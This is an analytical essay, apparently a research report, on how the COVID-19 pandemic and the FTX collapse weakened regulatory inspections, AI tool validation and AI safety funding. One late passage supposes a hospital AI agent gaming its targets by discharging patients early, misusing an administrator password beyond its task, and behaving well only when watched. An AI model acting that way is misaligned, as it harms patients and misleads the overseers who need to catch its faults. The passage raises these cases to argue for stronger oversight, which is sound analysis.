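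The FDA neither inspected nor tried to inspect about 7% of the high-risk American food plants due for a visit in 2019. The share rose to 40% in 2020 and 49% in 2021, according to Bloomberg Law.

### Air pollution

On 26 March 2020, the head of enforcement at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that the agency did not expect to seek penalties when the pandemic caused a company to miss routine monitoring, sampling, training or reporting. The memo, *COVID-19 Implications for EPA's Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Program* (Bodine, 2020), applied the policy retroactively from 13 March. Companies had to document what they had missed and why. But the EPA did not plan to ask them to catch up on monitoring that was due more often than every three months, so nobody would have those measurements.

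The memo did not permit extra pollution. Companies still had to report accidental releases, and the EPA continued its existing enforcement cases. Critics thought the memo would lead to pollution anyway, and Gina McCarthy, head of the Natural Resources Defense Council, called it an "open license to pollute" (SkyTruth, *EPA's temporary suspension of environmental enforcement seems to have reduced pollution reporting*, 2022). Several states and conservation groups sued. The EPA ended the policy on 31 August 2020.

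*More Permission to Pollute*, by the environmental data research network EDGI, found that few companies formally claimed the exemption. Yet companies ran about 2,000 fewer smokestack tests in March and April 2020 than in the same months of 2019, a fall of 40%. Factory closures and testing crews stuck at home could explain much of that drop even without the memo.

In *Deregulation in a Time of Pandemic*, Persico and Johnson (2020) compared daily air measurements from late February to late April in counties with at least six sites on the EPA's register of toxic releases and counties with fewer. After the memo, fine-particle pollution was about 12% higher in the counties with more sites, relative to the others. The published version, *The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2021), reports an 11.8% increase and links it to a 53% rise in COVID-19 cases.

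The difference-in-differences method, which Nguyen also used to study the FBI, works less well here because the memo came within days of the first lockdowns. Lockdowns emptied roads and closed businesses, probably to different degrees in industrial and rural counties. Persico and Johnson adjusted for stay-at-home orders and for how far people travelled, measured from their phones. But the pollution equation in their working paper has no term for other changes that affected every county at once, such as that spring's weather, so these could account for part of the 12%. A chart in Grist, an environmental news site, shows no similar rise after 26 March in the three previous years, which makes an ordinary seasonal change a less likely explanation.

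I find the health results harder to believe. An earlier version of the study put the rise in cases at almost 39%, according to E&E News' *Study of emissions and virus deaths implicates EPA policy*. One of the tests in the working paper also follows deaths for only six days after the memo, although COVID-19 usually takes weeks to kill. The study provides reasonable evidence that some industrial counties had dirtier air than they would otherwise have had, but much weaker evidence about how this affected people with the virus.

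State and local agencies do about 98.5% of the monitoring under the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution. The number of monitoring activities they reported fell by only 2.1% in the 2020 budget year, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Total National Reported Clean Air Act Compliance-Monitoring Activities Decreased Slightly* (2021). But this total counts reading a company's paperwork the same as walking through its plant. At the largest polluters, on-site work fell by 25% and off-site work rose by 4%. Full evaluations done entirely off-site nearly tripled.

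The inspector general did not check how thorough the off-site work was, and warned that such work might miss violations that a visit would catch. If an AI testing body's staff could no longer work alongside a developer's engineers and read the developer's documents instead, its evaluations could similarly become less thorough while the number it reported stayed the same.

Nationally, monitoring at the largest polluters was 16% below normal from April to June and 9% above it from July to September, so agencies made up part of the loss within months. They recovered much faster than the FDA, probably because state inspectors could drive to the plants they oversee. But local changes varied widely. Monitoring fell by more than 85% in Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands, and more than tripled in North Carolina and New Mexico.

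Companies did not always slow down when inspections did. Grist reported that many states kept permitting oil and gas drilling at a normal pace during the pandemic while they scaled back inspections and other enforcement. If AI development also continued at its normal pace while oversight shrank, the shock would give no extra time to correct misaligned AI.

### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors permanently at American nuclear power plants, but it required its staff to work from home from 20 March to 28 May 2020. Gibbs writes in *Lessons Learned and Best Practices on Oversight of Operating Reactors* that the NRC expected resident inspectors to visit their plants about every three business days.

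Inspectors still completed almost every annual inspection at nearly every plant that year, and spent about as many hours on inspection as in 2018, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the NRC's Pandemic Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants* (2021). They managed this partly because the NRC accepted the minimum number of checks its rules allowed and postponed some inspections that were due only every two or three years. The auditors judged that the NRC had adapted successfully, but said the NRC's own reviews were not detailed enough to show the drawbacks of its changes.

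At 19 sites, inspectors left at least one inspection unfinished. Most of these involved checks that can be made only during refuelling, when the reactor is shut down and many extra workers are on site, so inspectors who missed that period could not make up the check later in the year. The NRC also had to give up most of its full mock attacks, in which a team playing intruders tests a plant's guards. It completed one in 2020 and used a narrower inspection at 16 sites. According to an NRC presentation, the agency returned to its full inspection programme in November 2021 and planned no additional inspections because of the pandemic. The NRC also acknowledged in the presentation that some on-site work had no suitable remote substitute.

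Meanwhile, the plants asked for relief from safety rules. NRC's *NRR Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Public Health Emergency Response* (2021) describes how, from 28 March 2020, the agency offered to speed up its review of requests to exceed the limits on working hours. Over the next seven weeks it extended the offer to requests for relief from requirements on the retraining and medical examinations of reactor operators, security training, fire brigade training and emergency exercises. The first seven plants to ask for longer hours got 60-day exemptions within three days, according to Power Magazine. Staff at exempted plants could work up to 16 hours in a day.

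The NRC kept its legal standard, which allows exemptions only if they pose no undue risk to the public, and considered each request separately. But a plant could still have had tired operators, overdue fire training and fewer inspector visits in the same month. Each relaxation may have been reasonable on its own, as the changes at the Zurich control centre seemed to be. The NRC recognised this problem by November 2020, when its guidance for further requests covered the cumulative effect of exemptions. American plants had no serious accident during this period, but such accidents are so rare that this is weak evidence that the arrangements were safe.

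### Laws on other subjects

Legislators and officials could do much of their work by video, and governments kept making decisions that had little to do with the virus. *Association of temporary Environmental Protection Agency regulation suspension with industrial economic viability* lists several from 2020. On the first day of South Africa's lockdown, the environment minister published air pollution standards half as strict as the old ones. Greece approved a bill that allowed oil and gas exploration in previously protected areas. In Canada, Alberta's energy regulator suspended many monitoring requirements at the oil industry's request and without public consultation.

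These examples all come from critics of deregulation, so they can't show whether legislatures passed fewer laws overall. But governments did find time for other subjects during the emergency, at least when an industry was pressing them or a minister already had a plan. Legislators in several US states later limited health officials' emergency powers. Alberta's decision suggests that governments may drop consultation more readily than legislation. If AI companies asked for looser rules during a crisis, a government might well grant them while the people who would normally object were busy.

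The European Union's AI Act is the most direct test of how the pandemic affected AI lawmaking. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had promised AI legislation within her first 100 days, which ended in March 2020. In February the Commission instead published a white paper for discussion, so the plan had slipped before lockdowns began in Europe. It then extended the public consultation by a few weeks and proposed the Act in April 2021, a few months after its target of late 2020.

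The pandemic probably explains some of those months, but negotiations then lasted until 2024, so it accounts for a small part of the total delay. This is evidence against a strong version of the claim that crises push AI off the legislative agenda. But AI was already a Commission priority with officials assigned to it, and a subject without either might have fared worse. Europe also faced no urgent AI failure in 2020, so we can't tell from the Act's timetable whether ministers would have found time during a pandemic to deal with one within weeks.

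### Worry and attention

The *finite pool of worry* hypothesis, associated with the psychologist Elke Weber, holds that when people worry more about one danger, they worry less about others. It seemed to explain why concern about climate change in the United States fell during the recession after the 2008 financial crisis. The *finite pool of attention* hypothesis is instead about what people think and talk about. A person might stop reading about climate change during a pandemic and still be just as worried about it when asked.

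COVID-19 was a good test of both ideas because a new worry appeared almost everywhere at once. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen. Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues later compared surveys with Twitter activity and found that attention to climate change dropped as attention to COVID-19 rose, but that people who became more worried about the virus did not become less worried about the climate.

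So the evidence supports a finite pool of attention more than a finite pool of worry. Concern about climate change may have been unusually durable, though, because most people had formed their views on it years before the pandemic. Far fewer people have settled views about misaligned AI, so public concern about it could fade more easily if the subject disappeared from the news.

A loss of attention could matter even if people stayed just as worried about AI. A minister has to read a warning before acting on it, and a poll showing that voters still care about AI won't make ministers read that warning first during an emergency. Lost attention is therefore mainly a threat to the third step of correction, convincing those in charge. The threat is temporary because ministers can return to a neglected subject as soon as the emergency eases, whereas money or experienced staff can take years to replace.

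### Which work could continue

The pandemic mainly disrupted oversight that required someone to be in a particular place. Foreign drug inspections and mock attacks on nuclear plants stopped almost at once, while officials could still review records and draft laws from home. Very little of this loss came from a decision that other dangers mattered less, so most of it was not crowding out in the strict sense.

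The agencies also reassigned staff, but the evidence that this stopped other work is weaker. On 17 March 2020 the NRC set up a coordination team that included technical reviewers and project managers, and a second group prepared for many exemption requests. The NRC's report describes new ways to process requests faster but gives no count of any ordinary work the NRC delayed. The FBI's move to counterterrorism is much better evidence that reassignment can stop existing work.

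Most AI testing is done on computers, so a pandemic would probably interrupt it less than COVID-19 interrupted drug inspections. Testers can send prompts to a model from home if the developer gives them access. Some of the most sensitive work would stop, such as tests that use classified information about weapons, because people can read that information only in secure buildings. An international agreement to limit AI training might depend on inspectors visiting data centres in other countries, and closed borders would stop those visits as they stopped the FDA's. Before a crisis, governments could install monitoring equipment that both sides trust.

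In a pandemic, the greater danger to AI testing is probably that testers would be reassigned, as the FBI's fraud investigators were. Their skills are useful for modelling an epidemic or searching for drugs, and hospitals would want their advice on AI tools. Many hospitals adopted such tools in 2020 before anyone had tested them properly.

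## COVID-19: AI tools put into hospitals before they were tested

In March 2020, Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, expected at least three times as many patients as its 1,000 beds could hold. It planned a field hospital in an indoor running track and needed to decide which patients were stable enough to go there. It turned to the Epic Deterioration Index, a machine-learning tool from the company that supplied its electronic patient records. Reuter's *In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models* reports that no peer-reviewed study had shown how well the index worked.

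Every 15 minutes, Epic's index turns a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and nursing assessments into a score from 0 to 100. A high score means the patient may soon need intensive care or die. Epic released the index in 2017. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals tap Epic AI tool to identify COVID-19 patients* noted that it was trained on patients from before the pandemic, so nobody knew how it would perform on a new disease. In May 2020, Epic (2020) announced that more than 50 health systems were using it. Many hospitals were still struggling to check whether it worked, according to KFF Health News' *‘Err On The Side Of Patient Care’*. By early 2021, more than 100 hospitals had it. Two physicians complained in Undark's *Amid a Pandemic, a Health Care Algorithm Shows Promise and Peril* (2021) that doctors could see the score's variables but not the equations or data behind it.

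The FDA did not require clearance for much of the software that advises doctors, so no regulator had to waive a test of the index, and hospitals had to check such tools themselves when they had the least time to do it. The index may nevertheless meet the criteria for FDA regulation, according to PAIR Center's *A bold first toe into the uncharted waters*. Reuter surveyed 80 hospitals, and 12 of the 26 that replied had used machine learning or automated decision systems in their pandemic response. The FDA had cleared none of the models that hospitals built themselves. Some hospitals held back. Duke Health's data chief doubted that a model suited to one month's conditions would suit the next month's.

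### How well the index worked

Michigan tested the index during the first wave. *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (2021) covers 392 COVID-19 stays, 103 of which ended in deterioration, meaning intensive care, ventilation or death. Of the patients who scored 68.8 or more, 74% deteriorated, and doctors typically had 24 hours' notice. But this threshold identified only 39% of the patients who deteriorated. The index was no better at choosing people for the field hospital, since about one in ten of the patients it rated as low-risk later deteriorated. Karandeep Singh, who chaired the committee that oversaw such tools, told Reuter that his team didn't think these results were enough to base a decision on. They would still have considered using the index if patients had overwhelmed the hospital, which never happened.

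The University of Minnesota's health system was more careful. It ran the index at eight hospitals without showing doctors the scores, and compared the scores with what happened to 13,737 patients in early 2021. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) found that the index consistently overestimated risk. With the threshold set to catch half of the cases, a doctor would have had to look at 48 high scores to find one that came before a real deterioration.

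Researchers usually summarise such tools with a figure called the AUROC. This is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated than to one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled independent tests of several Epic tools and compared them with the company's own figures:

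| Epic tool | Epic's figure | Independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

On average, the Deterioration Index did about as well as Epic had claimed, but results varied by hospital, from 0.63 in one group of COVID-19 patients to 0.85 at a hospital in Connecticut. Edelson, Krumholz and Rhodes (2024) compared six warning scores at seven hospitals in the Yale system and found that the index did worse than a simple points system that nurses can add up by hand.

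Hospitals that adopted the index early were therefore mostly lucky, because they had the same reasons to trust Epic's sepsis tool, which turned out to be far worse than advertised. Hospitals also adopt poorly tested software in ordinary times, as they did with the sepsis tool, so the pandemic was only partly to blame. The pandemic mainly led more hospitals to rely on a tool sooner, for patients unlike those in its training data.

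### Models that learned the wrong thing

Researchers also rushed to build new models, many of them to diagnose COVID-19 from chest X-rays and CT scans. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for every such paper from January to early October 2020 and found 2,212. Most were irrelevant, and many others described their methods too poorly for anyone to reproduce them. That left 62 papers in the journal version of the review and 61 in the preprint, which is the source of the figures below. None of the models was fit for clinical use, although some papers reported accuracies of up to 99%.

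The source of the images explains some of these high scores. Training a model to detect COVID-19 also requires scans of people without it. Sixteen of the 61 papers took these scans from a public collection of pneumonia X-rays, and often did not mention that the patients were children aged one to five. The COVID-19 patients were adults, so a model could score well by learning to tell small children from adults, which would not help diagnose COVID-19 in adults.

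Researchers call this *shortcut learning*. Roberts and colleagues describe one check in which researchers removed the lungs from the images, and a model could still tell almost perfectly which collection an image came from. Very sick patients also tend to have their X-rays taken from the front because they can't stand up, so a model may learn to recognise the position instead of the disease.

Testing a model on images from a different source should expose such errors, but only 13 of the 61 papers claimed to have done this. In one of those, the supposedly separate images were already in the training data, which the researchers had not noticed because people kept merging public collections and publishing them under new names. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* adds that even a test on truly separate images may miss the problem, because the same shortcut can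 work in both sets.

Models based on ordinary patient data did little better. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) is a living review in the medical journal BMJ, meaning that it was updated as new studies appeared. The reviewers rated each study's risk of bias, which is the risk that flaws in its design made the model look better than it was. In spring 2020 the review covered 66 models, all at high or unclear risk, and the reviewers recommended none of them. The final version covers 606 models, or tests of models, that predict who will catch COVID-19 or how ill they will become. It rates 545 at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 29 at low risk. The most common fault was having too few patients.

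About four in ten of the newly developed models were already available as web calculators, score sheets or other tools that doctors could use. But Wynants and colleagues found five models that held up in well-designed studies, including one for predicting which hospital patients would deteriorate, so good work was possible under the pressure of the pandemic.

### Emergency authorisation and the antibody tests

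American law normally requires the FDA to approve or clear a new medical product before anyone sells it. When the health secretary declares an emergency, the FDA can instead issue an *emergency use authorisation*, which it can revoke at any time. It needs evidence that the product may be effective, and must judge that the likely benefits outweigh the risks and that no adequate approved alternative is available. This standard of proof is much lower than the one for approval, but someone outside the company still reviews the evidence.

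The FDA dropped even that review for antibody tests, which show whether someone has had the virus. From 16 March 2020 it let companies sell them without authorisation while it concentrated on tests for current infection, Medical Device Network reported. Within two weeks, 37 manufacturers had told the agency they would start selling, and by the end of April the number had reached 164, according to Fierce Biotech. Some tests performed poorly, and some had fraudulent labels.

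When few people have had a disease, many of the positive results from even a fairly good antibody test are wrong. Suppose 50 people in a group of 1,000 have had the virus, and the test detects 90% of them and gives a false positive to 5% of the rest. It will be positive for 45 people who have had the virus and about 48 who haven't. Officials were promoting these tests as a way to reopen the economy, so people with false positives could have gone back to work believing they were immune.

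In May the FDA required commercial manufacturers of antibody tests to apply for authorisation and recommended performance standards, but laboratories could still use tests they had developed themselves, according to O'Reilly's *What you should know on FDA’s new SARS-CoV-2 antibody test rules*. Quartz reported that by early 2021 the FDA had dropped 225 tests, sent warning letters to 15 companies and put 88 foreign firms on an import watch list. Two senior FDA officials, Jeff Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, wrote that the March policy had been "flawed".

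Strict review also did harm. In February 2020 the FDA's authorisation requirement held up laboratories' own tests for the virus while the official test kit was faulty, and the United States lost weeks. By the summer the FDA had sped up its review of tests for current infection by giving developers a template that set out what evidence to send. It had authorised 163 of these tests by 31 July, according to Shuren and Stenzel. RAPS reported that they also wanted the government to set up its own evaluation of test accuracy before the next outbreak, so that a crisis would not force a choice between no tests and unreviewed ones.

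### Vaccines and the RECOVERY trial

Vaccine developers moved faster than almost anyone expected and still ran the large trials. Vaccines normally go through three phases of trials: phase 1 checks safety and dose in a few dozen people, phase 2 measures the immune response in hundreds, and phase 3 compares the vaccine with a placebo in thousands or tens of thousands. Much of the decade this usually takes is spent waiting, because companies usually study the results of each phase before paying for the next and avoid making large quantities until they know that the vaccine works.

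For COVID-19 vaccines, the trial phases overlapped. Moderna injected its first volunteer on 16 March 2020 and began a phase 3 trial with 30,000 people on 27 July, while it was still following the people in phase 2. Pfizer and BioNTech combined the phases into one trial with more than 43,000 people. By November, 170 participants had fallen ill with COVID-19 at least a week after their second dose, 162 of them in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group. The FDA would not consider authorising a vaccine until at least half the participants had been followed for two months after their last dose. It authorised both vaccines in December.

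Governments paid for the overlap between stages of vaccine development. The US programme, Operation Warp Speed, spent billions of dollars on vaccines that might not work, including on manufacturing doses before the trials had finished. This early production is called manufacturing *at risk*. If a vaccine failed, the government would lose its money and throw the doses away, but no patient outside a trial would have received them.

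Money and overlap explain only part of the speed. Scientists had also worked on related coronaviruses and on mRNA vaccines for years, and the virus was spreading so fast that trials collected enough cases within months. But the trials had shorter follow-up and were too small to find very rare harms. In April 2021 the United States paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after doctors reported six cases of an unusual blood clot among more than 6.8 million doses.

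The British RECOVERY trial tested treatments in hospitals that were already crowded. It enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020, nine days after researchers at Oxford drafted the plan. Doctors filled in a short online form, and a computer randomly assigned each patient to usual care alone or usual care plus one of several treatments. The main outcome was whether the patient died within 28 days, which researchers could mostly learn from existing health service records.

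This design showed whether treatments worked when ordinary experience on the wards had not. The FDA had authorised emergency use of the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine in March, on weak evidence. In RECOVERY, 27% of patients who received it died, compared with 25% of those who didn't, and the FDA revoked the authorisation ten days after the trial's first results came out. Dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators from 41% to 29%, but didn't help patients who needed no oxygen and may have harmed them. American doctors had given blood plasma from recovered patients to more than 70,000 people in a programme with no comparison group, so nobody could tell whether it worked. Among more than 11,000 patients later compared in RECOVERY, the death rate was the same with plasma as without.

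Britain had the advantage of one national health service with shared records, but hospitals elsewhere could have tested the Epic index in a similar way at little cost, by hiding the scores on randomly chosen wards and comparing the results with those on other wards.

### AI agents in a future emergency

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, making decisions and using other software. In another pandemic, a hospital might ask one to assign beds, order supplies and arrange discharges, and armed forces might adopt agents under similar pressure. A trial like RECOVERY could show whether hospitals with the agent had fewer deaths and shorter waits, but it would be much less likely to show whether the agent was misaligned.

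The agent might learn to meet its targets by recording patients as stable a little early. Waiting times would improve, but some of those patients would die at home, and the hospital's records might never show these deaths. The health researcher Ziad Obermeyer raised this problem with COVID-19 models when he asked about patients who are sent home and "die and don't come back". Or a hurried technician might give the agent an administrator's password for one task, and the agent might keep using it for others. This wouldn't change deaths or waiting times, so the hospital would have to examine what the agent did as well as how its patients fared.

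The X-ray models had a simpler version of the same problem, since they scored well for the wrong reason. Researchers could find the shortcut the models used by looking at the images, but a misaligned agent might behave well only while someone was checking it.

This also limits how far the vaccine programmes can serve as a model. Governments could pay to overlap the phases because everyone knew how to run each one. No agreed test for misalignment exists, so extra money in the first month of an emergency would not buy one. Before a crisis, testing bodies could examine the agents hospitals are most likely to want and agree which permissions each could have during one. A hospital could then run an agent silently at first, as Minnesota did with the index, and compare its proposed actions with what staff decided. This would catch many ordinary mistakes, but not the misuse of a permission the agent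 did not yet have.

Any emergency approval for an agent should also have an end date. Revoking hydroxychloroquine's authorisation was easy because doctors could stop prescribing it. If a hospital had reassigned its bed managers and let their procedures lapse, it would find it much harder to switch off the agent that replaced them, even after someone found a fault in it.

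## The FTX collapse of 2022: a financial shock to AI safety funding

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, and the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, stopped paying grants. In less than a year, the fund had become one of the largest donors to research on misaligned AI. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from FTX's customers.

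Outside the AI companies, most people doing this research were funded by donations, mostly from a few very rich people. Many of these donors sympathised with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. The largest donor was Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

### How the Future Fund worked

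The Future Fund opened in late February 2022 and tried several ways of giving money away quickly. It gave more than 100 outside people, called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each. The regrantors proposed grants, which the fund's staff checked mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. The fund also received more than 1,700 applications in a three-week open call and funded 69 of them. Staff chose the largest grants themselves.

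By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 for AI worth about $20 million. Nearly half of the 262 were for less than $50,000. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the fund's grants for AI safety had reached about $32 million by August, though that may be too high if some were never paid.

The Future Fund's share of the field's donations is harder to estimate. In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million for AI safety, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, gave about $30 million. If they had given the same amounts in 2022, the Future Fund's six months of grants would have been about 30% of the three funders' total.

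The Future Fund's share of expected future funding was larger. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, writes that Open Philanthropy, which he runs, had predicted that the fund would eventually give tens of billions of dollars to reduce global catastrophic risks. The collapse cut Open Philanthropy's forecast of future funding for this work by more than half. Berger calls the prediction very wrong in hindsight, but grantees had also made plans based on the fund's promises.

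### After the bankruptcy

The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In an open letter, they warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (quoted in Fortune, 2022).

Grantees who had already received their money also risked losing it. A bankrupt company's lawyers can demand the return of some payments it made before it failed, known as *clawbacks*, so that creditors share what is left. FTX's lawyers listed more than 1,200 charitable donations and recovered about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without going to court, according to a 2024 forum post by Molly of Open Philanthropy. The total covers charities of every kind. The lawyers began with the largest donations but also sent letters to some people who had received less than $50,000. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information*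 (2023) reported that FTX wanted records from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group that had received at least $6.5 million.

An organisation that had to set its grant aside in case of a clawback couldn't use it for salaries. Open Philanthropy therefore invited applications from grantees in this position as well as from those whose grants had never arrived, but warned that many might not meet its usual standard. Its own assets had lost almost half their value during 2022, largely because Meta's share price had fallen. Rising interest rates that year hurt both technology shares and cryptocurrencies, so the field's two biggest funders were in trouble at the same time, though fraud turned FTX's losses into a collapse.

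In November Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on AI, pandemics and the effective altruism movement. It lifted the pause around the turn of the year, with a higher threshold for grants. In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023), Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, explains how it chose the new threshold. Staff ranked nearly all the grants of the previous 18 months, sorted them into tiers, and worked out how many tiers they could afford if the money had to last for decades. By value, about 40% of Open Philanthropy's own grants from that period would have qualified outright. The share rises to about 70% with the next tier, which staff would fund only under certain conditions.

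Karnofsky expected total spending to stay flat or rise, because good projects that had lost other support could now compete for it. The higher threshold therefore doesn't mean that the field lost 30% to 60% of its money. But the threshold did spread the shock from one donor to people who had never taken that donor's money.

There seems to be no public count of the projects that closed, shrank or never began. As a partial indication, *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* reports that two smaller funds, one of which often pays individuals to train or do independent research, later estimated a combined shortfall of about $1 million a month.

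Losing small projects can do damage that takes years to appear. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a students' side project that trained people for careers in AI safety. The first group had five fellows, and the project had no permanent full-time staff. The project is now called MATS and trains groups of around 100 several times a year, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. If a similar project failed for lack of money in early 2023, the field would have fewer trained researchers around now, and no one would trace the shortage to FTX.

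### Who pays for safety work now

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 because of its growing work for other donors, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). It directed more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. Its giving for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. It was on track to give $2 billion to all causes in 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

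Far more may come from people and foundations that own shares in AI companies. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, valued the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion and noted that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. She estimated that the two companies' planned stock market listings would create about $370 billion in charitable assets. If the owners gave away a tenth of this each year, donations to all causes would total almost $40 billion a year. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* warns that such totals are highly uncertain because they depend on the valuations of two potentially volatile companies.

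AI companies also pay for their own safety teams, but they don't publish comparable totals. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimated that four companies spent about $32 million a year, by multiplying guesses at each team's size by the cost of an employee. The companies have grown so much since then that this figure is out of date. Government testing institutes are the remaining source of funding, and they depend on public budgets.

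Suppose that shares in AI companies lose half their value and other shares lose a fifth. The table uses invented round numbers to show what might happen to four organisations:

| Organisation | Yearly spending before | Yearly spending after |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation with $10 billion, all in AI shares, giving away 10% a year | $1 billion | $500 million |
| Foundation with $10 billion, a quarter of it in AI shares, giving away 10% a year | $1 billion | $725 million |
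| AI company that earns $20 billion and raises $10 billion a year from investors | $30 billion | $20 billion if investors stop |
| Government testing institute | $100 million | $100 million until the next budget |

The AI company was relying on new investment for a third of its spending, so it has to cut that much even if it keeps every customer. If it cut every team equally, a safety team of 300 would fall to 200. A company with cash in the bank could spread the cuts over time, while one whose customers were themselves AI start-ups would have to cut more.

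The first foundation's new grants could fall much further than the table shows. If it had already promised $600 million a year to existing grantees, it would have had $400 million for new work before the fall and been $100 million short afterwards. It might also be unable to sell its shares. Employees of a private company can usually sell shares only when the company arranges a sale, and a company in trouble may not arrange one.

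Moskovitz's fortune is a real example of the second row, though with Meta shares instead of AI shares. Berger writes in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy had tentatively planned to give $500 million to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective work on global health. After the market fell, Open Philanthropy gave $350 million. That was still more than the $300 million it gave the year before, so the charities lost some of the growth they might have expected.

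### When companies cut safety staff

Companies have closed several teams that worked on the harms of their own AI, but only some gave money as the reason. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, he laid off about half of its staff, including nearly all of a team that studied bias and other harms in its algorithms. He said the company was losing more than $4 million a day. In early 2023, Microsoft closed a team that helped product designers apply its AI principles, during 10,000 layoffs that its chief executive linked to customers' caution about spending. Microsoft had just announced a multi-billion-dollar investment in OpenAI, and it kept a separate office that sets its rules for AI.

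Meta split up its Responsible AI team in late 2023 and moved most of the members to teams building generative AI, saying it wanted them closer to its products. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders left, and said other research groups would take on the work. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI closed a smaller team that worked on preparing for advanced AI in October 2024, and another concerned with the company's mission in February 2026. It described the second closure as a routine reorganisation.

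The teams working most closely on misalignment therefore lost out while their company was growing fast. The teams that Twitter and Microsoft cut to save money mostly worked on bias and other product harms. So there is no clear case yet of a company cutting misalignment research because it ran short of money.

Some of these researchers might keep their jobs in a crash. Methods that train a model to follow instructions also make it easier to sell, and OpenAI developed one of the most important of them partly as safety research. A company short of money would have good reason to keep the people who do this work. It would have less reason to keep those who look for signs that a finished model is deceiving its testers, because their work mainly finds problems that can delay a release. The first two steps of correction, noticing a failure and finding its cause, depend most on this second group.

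### Whether the recovery could happen again

The loss of FTX's money did not cripple AI safety research, and within three years of the collapse the field had far more money than before. Redwood Research, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy was already supporting in 2022, received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025 and later helped investigate a breach by OpenAI's agents.

But funding didn't recover immediately. Berger wrote in early 2024 that Open Philanthropy had spent 2023 mainly hiring people to assess grants, and that its grants on catastrophic risks hadn't yet risen much. Its technical AI safety team also had a slow start in 2024, so most of the growth came in 2025. If a misaligned system had appeared in 2023, the field would still have been short of money.

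The gap was also small next to the budget of the largest surviving donor, Open Philanthropy. The Future Fund's AI safety grants were running at about $64 million a year, roughly a tenth of what Open Philanthropy gave to all causes in 2022. Open Philanthropy also had room to give more. Karnofsky calculated in January 2023 that if it roughly doubled its spending on long-term risks, the money would last about 20 years. Meta's shares then rose again, and by March 2024 Open Philanthropy had regained about half of what it had lost.

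The AI boom accounted for much of the rest of the field's recovery. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Over the next year, governments set up testing institutes, AI companies hired more safety researchers and the public began to take an interest in the risks. People who lost Future Fund grants in 2022 were therefore looking for work just before the field expanded quickly.

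If the whole AI sector fell at once, much of this would reverse. Companies would lay off staff while the foundations that own their shares cut grants, so researchers who lost company jobs would find fewer grant-funded ones, and vice versa. The oldest donors might lose money too. Moskovitz has been moving his money out of Meta, but he and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, which Tallinn led in 2021. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that she and Moskovitz are approaching the rate of giving at which they would spend their whole fortune, so they have less room to give more than they did in 2023.

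The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* points out that the new money, unlike Bankman-Fried's, is backed by companies with real revenue. This makes a repeat of FTX, in which nearly everything vanished within a week, much less likely. The money could still lose half its value or more, as Meta's shares did in 2022. A crash might also slow AI development, which would give a smaller group of safety researchers more time.

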